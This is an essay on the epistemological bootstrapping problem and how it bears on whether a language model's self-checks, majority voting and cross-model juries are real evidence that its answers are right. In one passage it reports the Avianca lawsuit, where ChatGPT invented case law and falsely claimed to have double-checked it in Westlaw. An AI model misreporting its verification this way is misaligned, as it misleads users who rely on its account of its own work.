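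Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Most versions add that the person must have no evidence against the belief. Each of Roxanne's steps seems justified under reliabilism. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". Believing the gauge is also a reliable process, because the gauge works, and the theory doesn't require her to know that it does. Deduction preserves truth, and induction from a long record of success is usually reliable. So her final belief should be justified too, although she has done nothing to test the gauge.

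The problem can arise even without the induction. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. If a single reading of "full" justifies her in believing that the tank is full, she can deduce that the gauge is always right.

### Easy knowledge or skepticism

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory, not only reliabilism, that allows a source to give someone knowledge before that person knows the source is reliable. Philosophers call this basic knowledge. By reasoning from it, a person can apparently reach what Cohen calls easy knowledge, which seems to require much more work than the person has done.

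In one of his examples, a table looks red to someone, who concludes that it is red and therefore that it is not a white table under a red light. The last step is valid, but a white table under a red light would have looked the same. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, gives a closer parallel to Roxanne, in which he tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. He concludes that each card is the colour it looks, and counts his vision as having worked each time. This reasoning is a problem for theories that don't refer to reliable processes, such as James Pryor's dogmatism. On that theory, someone to whom a thing looks red is justified in believing that it is red unless there is evidence to the contrary.

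The obvious remedy is to require prior justification for believing that a source is reliable. For a fuel gauge, this costs little, since Roxanne could use a dipstick or ask a mechanic. It costs much more when applied to perception as a whole. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, sets out the difficulty as two claims that both seem reasonable:

- We cannot have justified perceptual beliefs without prior justification for believing that perception is reliable.
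- We cannot have justification for believing that perception is reliable without prior justified perceptual beliefs.

If both are true, nobody can have any justified perceptual beliefs. Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to this kind of skepticism, so we may have to accept some bootstrapping in order to know anything.

Adding another source does not remove the difficulty. In *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, Melchior considers someone who tests one thermometer with a second. If that person has no other way to tell whether both are wrong, inferring from their readings that both are accurate is still bootstrapping. Melchior concludes that we have to accept easy knowledge, accept skepticism or give up closure, which is roughly the principle that someone who knows one thing, and knows that a second follows from it, also knows the second.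 Without closure, Roxanne could know that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, yet not know that the reading is correct.

Several philosophers have tried to keep the requirement of prior justification without becoming skeptics. Crispin Wright holds that we are entitled to trust fundamental faculties such as perception without any evidence that they are reliable. *Is justification easy or impossible?* (Taylor, 2015) proposes that a person can be directly aware of a source's legitimacy without first forming a belief about it, which would stop the regress. *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* (Altschul, 2012) argues instead that the requirement over-intellectualizes knowledge. Young children, for example, seem to learn a lot by looking, without any view about whether their eyesight is reliable.

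Cohen's own solution, published in 2010, is that we can justify trust in perception before looking at anything. Suppose a card looks red. If looking red is a good reason to believe something is red, we may conclude, within the supposition, that the card is red. We can then drop the supposition and keep the conditional that if the card looks red, it is red. On this view, no step in the coloured-card test is mistaken, but the test adds nothing to the justification we already had.

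Van Cleve objects that an experience justifies a belief only in someone who is having the experience, so merely supposing that a card looks red justifies nothing. His example comes from Descartes, who held that an atheist can be certain of a theorem while perceiving it clearly, but not afterwards. Descartes thought he could recover this certainty because he had proved that God exists and would not let clear perceptions be false. If Cohen's method worked, the atheist could show by supposition alone that whatever anyone clearly perceives is true, and would be as well off as Descartes. Van Cleve's objection seems strong if experiences justify beliefs directly, but Cohen thinks they do so by supplying reasons, which we can also reason from hypothetically.

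### No-lose investigations

Titelbaum starts from an old idea, that an investigation which could not have undermined a conclusion cannot support it either. He makes it precise by comparing what a person knows before an investigation with what evidence can justify afterwards. An investigation of a claim $p$ is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

1. Beforehand, the person has no justification for $p$.
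2. Beforehand, she knows that she won't have justification for "not $p$" afterwards.
3. Beforehand, she knows that if $p$ is true, she will have justification for $p$ afterwards.

Titelbaum claims that a correct theory of justification does not allow such investigations, apart from special cases such as those involving memory loss. He gives the example of a king who wants to know whether the jester Giacomo is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't, so the king knows he will hear tales of conquest either way. As it happens, the stories are true. It would be absurd for the king to learn anything about Giacomo this way, but a theory that lets him believe each true story also lets him conclude that Giacomo is a ladies' man.

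Roxanne's case meets the first condition because she begins with no view about her gauge. It meets the second if she knows that she will count every reading as correct. It meets the third if bootstrapping with a reliable gauge does justify its conclusion and she knows this, because she then knows in advance that, if her gauge is reliable, ten days of readings will justify her trust in it. A theory that permits her reasoning therefore permits a no-lose investigation.

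To secure the second condition, Titelbaum adds that Roxanne's brother may drive the car or put in some fuel each day. Otherwise the readings might give her some reason to doubt the gauge, for example if it went from "empty" to "full" overnight in a locked garage.

Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and rejected it because a person who checks whether she is conscious can't find out that she isn't, yet she surely knows that she is. Titelbaum replies that she already has justification for believing she is conscious before she checks, so her check doesn't meet the first condition for a no-lose investigation.

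His definition also helps show which theories have the problem. Suppose that people can always tell when they lack justification for a claim. If Roxanne ended up without justification for trusting the gauge, she would notice. By the third condition, she could then infer that the gauge is unreliable, which the second condition rules out. So she must end up with justification for trusting the gauge. But she could work this out before the first reading, and knowing that she will have justification for a claim is normally enough to give her that justification already. That contradicts the first condition, so no-lose investigations are impossible on this view. Reliabilists can't avoid the problem this way, because they think that people often can't tell whether their beliefs are justified. Titelbaum concludes that reliabilists probably have to give up closure.

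This explains well why Roxanne's result is worthless, but it doesn't identify the step where she goes wrong, and it applies only to someone who can predict how the investigation will go. A Roxanne who had never thought about epistemology would fail the third condition, but her reasoning would seem just as bad. Titelbaum allows that bootstrapping may have other faults.

### No Feedback

In 2010, Jonathan Weisberg proposed a rule, No Feedback, that does identify a faulty step. In Cohen's simplified version, the rule concerns reasoning from some premises to an intermediate conclusion, and from there to a final one. If the premises do not support the final conclusion by themselves, the second inference fails.

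Roxanne's premises are the ten readings. From them she infers that the tank held those amounts of fuel and that the readings were correct, and then concludes that the gauge is reliable. A list of readings such as "full, ¼, ½" is not by itself evidence that a gauge works, so No Feedback blocks her last inference. If she had also used a dipstick, its measurements would be among her premises, and together with the readings they would support her conclusion.

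The rule also helps reliabilists who reply that bootstrapping is itself unreliable because it approves bad gauges as readily as good ones. Vogel had asked how a process could be unreliable if every step in it is reliable, but on Weisberg's account the last step isn't reliable when taken in this way. Vogel had also objected that any piece of reasoning can be described as many different processes, some reliable and some not. Briesen answers that reliabilists face this difficulty everywhere. For example, recognising a maple tree through a window can be described as using good eyesight, which is reliable, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which usually isn't. Reliabilists therefore need a principled way to choose between such descriptions whether or not they reject bootstrapping.

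Cohen argues that No Feedback blocks too much. A gauge reading "full" does not support the claim that the reading is correct. So if the rule applies to every kind of inference, Roxanne may believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but may not conclude that the two match. That violates closure in a very simple case. If the rule applies only to induction, it does not block her from concluding that the gauge is always right when she knows that it is either always right or always wrong, because she can then reach that conclusion by deduction.

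Barnett gives another reason to doubt that the fault lies in the last step. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings and a broken gauge shows one of them at random. It would be right ten times in a row about once in ten million trials. If Roxanne were justified in believing that all ten readings were correct, she could hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge was working. Barnett concludes that she went wrong much earlier, when she believed the tank was full.

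McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, discusses Martin Davies's distinction between deciding what to believe and settling a question, which may explain why Roxanne's reasoning can seem both valid and useless. If she already has a justified belief that the tank is full, consistency requires her to accept that the reading is correct. But to settle whether the gauge can be trusted, she has to treat this as an open question, and while it is open she can't rely on the readings. McBride thinks the distinction is incomplete because it doesn't explain why some inferences of this kind seem much worse than others.

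Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that Weisberg has no good grounds for rejecting this type of reasoning altogether, and that doing so would be unwelcome. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science to argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to stop Roxanne. They cite Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980), which defends using part of a theory to test that same theory. For example, a law might state that a gas's pressure times its volume equals a constant times its temperature. A scientist can assume the law to calculate the constant from one set of measurements, then use that constant to test the law on a second set.

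This procedure relies on the law it is testing, but the second set of measurements could still contradict the law. Glymour required that such a test have some possible outcome that would count against the hypothesis. Roxanne's procedure fails this requirement because she counts every gauge reading as correct. A restriction like Glymour's agrees with Titelbaum's diagnosis and still allows circular reasoning when the outcome could count against the conclusion.

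### Bootstrapping and self-verification

Roxanne's gauge shows only the fuel level, but some sources can also testify to their own reliability. Barnett calls accepting such testimony self-verification. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer truthfully, knaves always answer falsely and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him.

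Unlike bootstrapping, this procedure can have an unfavourable result, because a fool might say no, so a yes carries some information. Suppose that Raymond thinks the three types equally likely. Knights and knaves always say yes (the knaves falsely), and fools say yes half the time. After hearing yes, Raymond should think the islander 40% likely to be a knight, 40% likely to be a knave and 20% likely to be a fool. The probabilities of knight and knave have risen by the same amount, so the chance that the islander's next answer is true is still one half.

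Barnett uses such cases to work out how far to trust a source whose reliability is uncertain. He defines its expected reliability as an average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

$$ER=\sum_n \Pr(\text{the source is right } n\% \text{ of the time})\times n\%$$

When we have no other evidence about a matter and no reason to expect errors in one direction, our confidence in a source's report should equal the source's expected reliability. Suppose Roxanne thinks her source is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin toss. Its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. If she gives each report a confidence of 75%, her estimate of the source's reliability stays the same however many reports she collects. The estimate rises only if she trusts the reports more than she should.

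On this account, Roxanne and Raymond both make the mistake of believing a source without already having good reason to think it reliable. Barnett concludes that using a doubtful source to assess itself is wrong, but no more so than trusting it on anything else.

He qualifies this claim because a source's testimony about itself can be less credible than its other testimony. Carol visits an island that has only knights and fools, in equal numbers as far as she knows. When an islander, A, tells her that another islander, B, is a knight, she should be 75% confident that this is true. When A says that he himself is a knight, she should be only 67% confident:

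$$\Pr(A\text{ is a knight}\mid A\text{ says so})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac23$$

The reason is that a fool who answers wrongly about himself always claims to be a knight. When he answers wrongly about others, he sometimes calls a knight a fool, so those errors go in both directions. The difference would reverse if Carol thought that each islander had only a 20% chance of being a knight. A's claim to be a knight would then raise his own chance to 33%, while his claim that B is one would raise B's chance to only 27%. Barnett therefore treats the effect as a bias that depends on the mixture of sources, not as vicious circularity.

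Keith DeRose defended Descartes by arguing that using a faculty can reveal that it is unreliable, so it is worth something when the faculty supports its own reliability instead. Barnett replies that this support is often too weak to justify belief. It is also worthless against Descartes' most extreme worry, that a demon has made his reason systematically wrong, because such a faculty would still support its own reliability, just as a knave who always lies would say he is honest.

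Barnett does not think this makes skepticism unavoidable. He suggests that a person's own faculties may differ from outside sources such as gauges and witnesses. If we are justified in using reason and perception without first showing that they are reliable, then on his view we do nothing further wrong when we use them to check themselves. He only sketches this idea, and it doesn't make Roxanne's use of the gauge legitimate.

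### When a source could contradict itself

Steup (2013), in *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, argues that some circularity is harmless. Nobody can argue that memory is reliable without using memory, and the same is true of our other faculties. Steup also argues that if all such circularity were vicious, nobody could give a good argument for the reliability of anything, even a car.

He therefore distinguishes three cases. It is foolish to use a crystal ball to confirm its own reliability, because crystal balls are plainly unreliable. It is dogmatic to consider a witness reliable solely because he says so. But when a witness provides a rich body of testimony, it can be benign to use that testimony critically to assess him.

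Detailed testimony can help because it gives a witness many chances to contradict himself. A witness who describes where everyone stood, what they said and when each person left may give an account that can't be true, while one who says only "I am reliable" takes little risk. An honest and observant witness can usually avoid contradictions more easily than someone who is guessing.

Roxanne could use the same idea by parking the car, turning the ignition off and on, and reading the gauge three times within a minute. If a broken gauge shows one of five readings at random, there is a 1 in 25 chance that all three will agree. If she initially thought the gauge was equally likely to be perfect or random, agreement should raise her confidence that it is perfect from 50% to 96%.

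But a stuck gauge would also give the same reading every time. If she had thought the gauge equally likely to be perfect, random or stuck, three matching readings would raise the chance that it is perfect only from 33% to 49%. Cohen makes a similar point about his colour vision. If the colours of the cards had seemed unstable, he would have had reason to doubt his vision, so their apparent stability is some evidence in its favour. But the test would go just as smoothly if red things always looked green to him. Consistency is therefore good evidence only against errors that vary from one test to the next.

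The three-reading test also depends on Roxanne knowing, from a source other than the gauge, that the amount of fuel in a parked car barely changes in a minute. Without such background knowledge, she could not recognise a contradiction. The test avoids the faults that philosophers find in her original procedure, because the readings could have differed and their agreement directly supports the gauge's reliability. She can use the test without believing any of the readings, since her evidence is only that they matched.

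## When a model's check on itself is evidence

Roxanne's record of her fuel gauge could not have contradicted the gauge, and it depended on nothing else. Her case suggests two questions about any method that seems to confirm a model's answer: could it have contradicted the answer, and does its result depend on anything besides the process that produced the answer?

### Which methods can go against an answer

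Contrastive decoding and activation steering change what a model writes but don't indicate whether its answer is right. Reasoning before answering is similar, except that a reader can check the written steps.

Voting and self-checks can count against an answer, since samples may disagree and a model may reject what it wrote. But some models hardly ever reject anything, so their approval is weak evidence. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models judge individual steps in solutions to hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 overwhelmingly labelled steps as correct, whichever model had written them.

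A model checks its answer with the same weights that produced it, so the check is never fully independent of the answer, but it can be partly independent. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's verdict on its own answer relied on a signal other than the answer's token probabilities. In chain-of-verification, the original question might ask for people born in a given city, while the check asks where one of those people was born. Voting over samples lacks this partial independence, because each sample repeats the process that produced the first answer.

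### Bayes' rule for a self-check

Bayes' rule measures how much a verdict should change our confidence. Let $a$ be the share of a model's answers that are right, $h$ the share of right answers that its check accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{ah}{ah+(1-a)f}$$

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h)+(1-a)(1-f)}$$

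In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiment, 75.5% of Gemma's answers were right, and Gemma accepted 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. For 1,000 questions, these rates give the following counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong answers | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |
| Share right | 82% | 16% | 75.5% |

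Acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right only from 75.5% to about 82%, while rejection lowers it to about 16%. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are about 3 to 1. Acceptance multiplies these odds by $h/f$, which is 0.98/0.68, or 1.44. Rejection multiplies them by $(1-h)/(1-f)$, which is 0.02/0.32, or one sixteenth. Gemma's rejections are therefore much stronger evidence than its acceptances, but they are rare.

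If a check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, $h/f$ is 1 and acceptance doesn't change the probability that an answer is right, however often the check accepts. The formula also implies that the probabilities after each verdict, weighted by how often that verdict occurs, average to the probability before the check. Here, 0.907 × 82% + 0.093 × 16% is 75.5%, apart from rounding. A check can therefore raise our confidence only if it might instead have lowered it, which is a version of Titelbaum's point about investigations that cannot fail.

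### Repeating the check

If repeated checks made their mistakes independently of one another, each acceptance would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 1.44. The probability that it is right would be 82% after one acceptance, 86% after two and over 99% after ten.

The probability that an answer is right rises much less if the model makes the same mistakes each time it checks. Suppose the model always accepts 60% of its wrong answers, because it finds them plausible, and accepts each of the others 20% of the time, so that it still accepts 68% of wrong answers overall. Suppose it also accepts the same 98% of right answers every time. After ten acceptances, the probability is then only 83%, because repeated checks catch nearly all the wrong answers that the model sometimes rejects but none of those it always accepts.

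Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found this kind of persistence in six models that answered questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. When the researchers hid the first answer and had a model solve the problem again, it repeated the error 79% of the time. They also ran five rounds in which each verdict served as feedback for the next attempt. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and at most 6% ended up right.

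The models were especially likely to accept their own errors. *Hard2Verify* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may be hard to spot. Jin and colleagues allowed for this by having each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, with the authorship hidden. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 to 90% of its own.

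A more specific check did better. When a fresh attempt disagreed with an accepted answer, the model stated the smallest visible difference between the two. A separate run then looked for that difference in the image without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12.1% of the correct ones. A wrong answer was therefore about twice as likely to be overturned as a correct one, which makes being overturned useful but fairly weak evidence of an error. The model's weights stayed the same, but the check now looked for something that could count against the answer, as Glymour required of a scientific test. However, the check relied on an image that the model could examine again, and a question about a stored fact offers no similar evidence.

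### Agreement among witnesses

Voting relies on agreement, and philosophers have long discussed when agreement is evidence. In 1946, C. I. Lewis considered unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A witness who is wrong could tell any of many false stories, so two wrong witnesses would rarely tell the same one. If two witnesses' stories match, the most likely explanation is that both are telling the truth.

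Lewis thought that each report had to be at least slightly credible by itself. Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that this was unnecessary, because enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, by Erik Olsson, explains why standard probability theory supports Lewis. Let $A$ be the claim and let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two reports of it. The reports are independent if, once we know whether $A$ is true, one gives no further information about the other. In that case,

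$$\frac{P(A\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\neg A\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid A)}{P(E_1\mid\neg A)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid A)}{P(E_2\mid\neg A)}$$

A report that is worthless by itself is equally likely whether or not $A$ is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, no matter how many such reports there are.

Michael Huemer proved a result of this kind in 1997, as did Olsson in 2002 and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003. Their results do not settle the wider debate about whether coherence can justify beliefs. Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that the results have limited significance for theories of justification. Huemer later adopted weaker definitions of independence and of a worthless report, under which agreement can support a claim that neither report supports alone. Olsson replies that the original definitions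 are standard and have proved useful in many fields.

Agreement between independent witnesses is strong evidence even if each is only slightly credible, especially when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has eleven equally likely answers, each witness is right 30% of the time, and wrong reports are spread evenly over the ten wrong answers. One report makes its answer 30% likely, two matching reports make it 65% likely, and three make it 89% likely. On a yes-or-no question with witnesses who are right 60% of the time, three matching reports make their answer only 77% likely. This helps explain why voting works better in open-ended mathematics than on yes-or-no questions.

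Samples from one model are not independent in the sense the argument requires, because they share the model's tendency to favour certain answers. If one sample wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, we have more reason to expect the same from a second, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

### Copies of the same newspaper

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, he was discussing whether a person could give a word a meaning that nobody else could understand. If only the person's memory shows what the word meant before, nothing else can confirm that memory. The comparison also fits voting naturally, although Wittgenstein's point was about whether there was any meaning to remember,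 not how far to trust memory as evidence.

Comparing samples to copies of a newspaper slightly understates the value of voting, because samples can disagree. If twenty samples give eight different answers, the model has no settled answer and the user has reason to doubt all of them. If all twenty agree, the user learns that the model has a settled answer. How strongly this supports the answer depends on how often the model's settled answers are right, which the user can't learn by drawing more samples.

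Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure the loss of information with a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of votes and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. If $\bar\rho$ is 0, every vote counts in full, and if it is 1, all the votes together count as one. Adding votes cannot raise $n_{\text{eff}}$ above $1/\bar\rho$. The model from the earlier example, which is right in 95% of samples on 60% of questions and in only 5% of samples on the rest, makes errors with a correlation of about 0.80. So 25 of its samples carry as much information about its average error rate as 1.2 independent ones. The formula does not give the accuracy of a majority vote.

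Hossain and colleagues applied it to different models judging which of two responses was better. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

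*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found no clear benefit from mixing models from different companies, but mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in errors. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. The larger group was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%) because the small models were much weaker judges.

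A second model can still help where more samples from the first would not. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several separately trained models each solved a problem once, and the program chose the answer that most of them reached. This beat voting within a single model by up to 20 points on competition mathematics. Having a model score its own candidate answers gave almost no improvement. Voting across models helps because the models make different errors, and varied answers alone are not enough. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) draws this distinction for forecasts, where a crowd's estimates may be widely spread but all wrong in the same direction. Similarly, raising the temperature makes a model's samples more varied without making their errors independent.

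### Reflection as ratification

Philosophers disagree about whether people gain much from checking their own beliefs. Ernest Sosa holds that reflection makes our beliefs more reliable. Hilary Kornblith replies that it usually amounts to "little more than a ratification" of what we already believed, and leaves us more confident but no more accurate. Nagel (2024) tests Kornblith's view on language models in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*.

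Her main example is a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. In 2023, a lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find earlier cases that would support his client, and the model invented several. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case appeared in legal databases such as Westlaw, which it had no access to. Nagel's explanation is that the model was producing a probable continuation of the conversation. Because the conversation already stated that the case existed, an invented source was more likely than a retraction.

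She contrasts this with step-by-step reasoning. Google's PaLM model solved 12.5% of a set of school-level word problems when it answered directly, and 43.0% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". PaLM could already do each sum separately, and the prompt only made it write down the intermediate results. The model was using other things it had learned that bore on the question, instead of justifying an answer it had already given.

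Nagel also gave GPT-4 a problem about ordering pizzas for a basketball tournament. When it reasoned first, it got the right answer, 39, and could then explain how. When she made it answer in a single sentence, it gave 61. Asked to explain that number, it calculated 41, flagged an error, and ended on 64. Nagel concludes that Kornblith is right about one thing, that reflection works worst after a mistake, when we most need it.

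She herself thinks reflection helps mainly when people discuss their reasoning with others. People tend to collect arguments for what they already believe but judge other people's arguments fairly strictly. Listeners can therefore catch an error that the person explaining a mistaken belief may miss. On one well-known logic puzzle, small groups do much better than individuals, even when their members start out divided between two wrong answers. Someone reflecting alone can get some of this benefit by imagining what a critic would say.

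Nagel's chatbot examples come from only a few conversations in 2023, and newer experiments only partly support her account. Gemma approved most of its answers when it checked them, but it rejected wrong answers far more often than right ones, which it could not have done by merely continuing the conversation in the most agreeable way. Kornblith's claim that self-examination "fails utterly" to find people's errors would be too strong if applied to Gemma.

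Nagel's emphasis on other people has held up better. Jin and colleagues found that models judge other models' errors more strictly than their own, and other researchers found that a model more readily flags a planted error when the error appears to come from outside its own reasoning. However, Nagel notes that groups of people reason better only when their members disagree. If the strongest models make the same mistakes, they may disagree too little for discussion to help.

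### More accurate, but can the user tell?

A method can make answers more accurate without giving its user good reason to think so. The worked example for Gemma depended on an answer key. Without one, a user would see only that Gemma accepts 91% of its answers. A check that accepted 91% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones would look the same to the user, but its acceptances would be no evidence that an answer was right. A user who, like Roxanne, believed every verdict would put Gemma's accuracy at 91% instead of 75.5% and conclude that the check never makes mistakes.

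Even without an answer key, contradictions can show that a model's check on itself is unreliable, as when it accepts both Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia. But a model that wrongly accepts Sydney and rejects Canberra would pass this test.

Agreement among answers has the same limitation. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 wordings of the question for each person. GPT-4's individual answers were right 54.4% of the time, but when all 32 of its answers for a person matched, the date was right 90.8% of the time. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, also gave 32 matching answers for 20 people, but only one of those dates was right. Someone who saw only the matching answers could not tell which model to trust.

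Jacomy and Borra argue that perfect agreement among a model's answers reasonably rules out luck, and that GPT-4 therefore knows when Steve Jobs was born. By that standard, Falcon-7B would also know the one date it got right, although its other 19 equally consistent answers were false. Perfect agreement seems to rule out luck only in a model whose consistent answers are usually right, and Jacomy and Borra had to check answers against Wikipedia to identify those models.

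A reliabilist may say that a user who relies on a good check is justified in believing the answers that pass it, even if the user has never tested the check. But according to most of the diagnoses of Roxanne's mistake, the user can't conclude from the verdicts alone that the check is good.

Outside evidence about a model's self-check may apply only to questions like those tested. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested how well five small models could separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B's self-check scored 0.89 on a set of science questions, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.67 on TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. TinyLlama's self-check scored 0.36 on TruthfulQA with the default prompt, so the answers it rated higher were more likely to be wrong. A user who had tested Qwen's check on science questions would trust it too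 much on popular misconceptions.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. About 200 questions with known answers would give a model like Gemma some 50 wrong answers to judge, enough to estimate the share it accepts to within about 13 points. That estimate would be precise enough to distinguish Gemma's check, which accepts 68% of wrong answers, from a useless one that accepts 98% of answers whether they are right or wrong.
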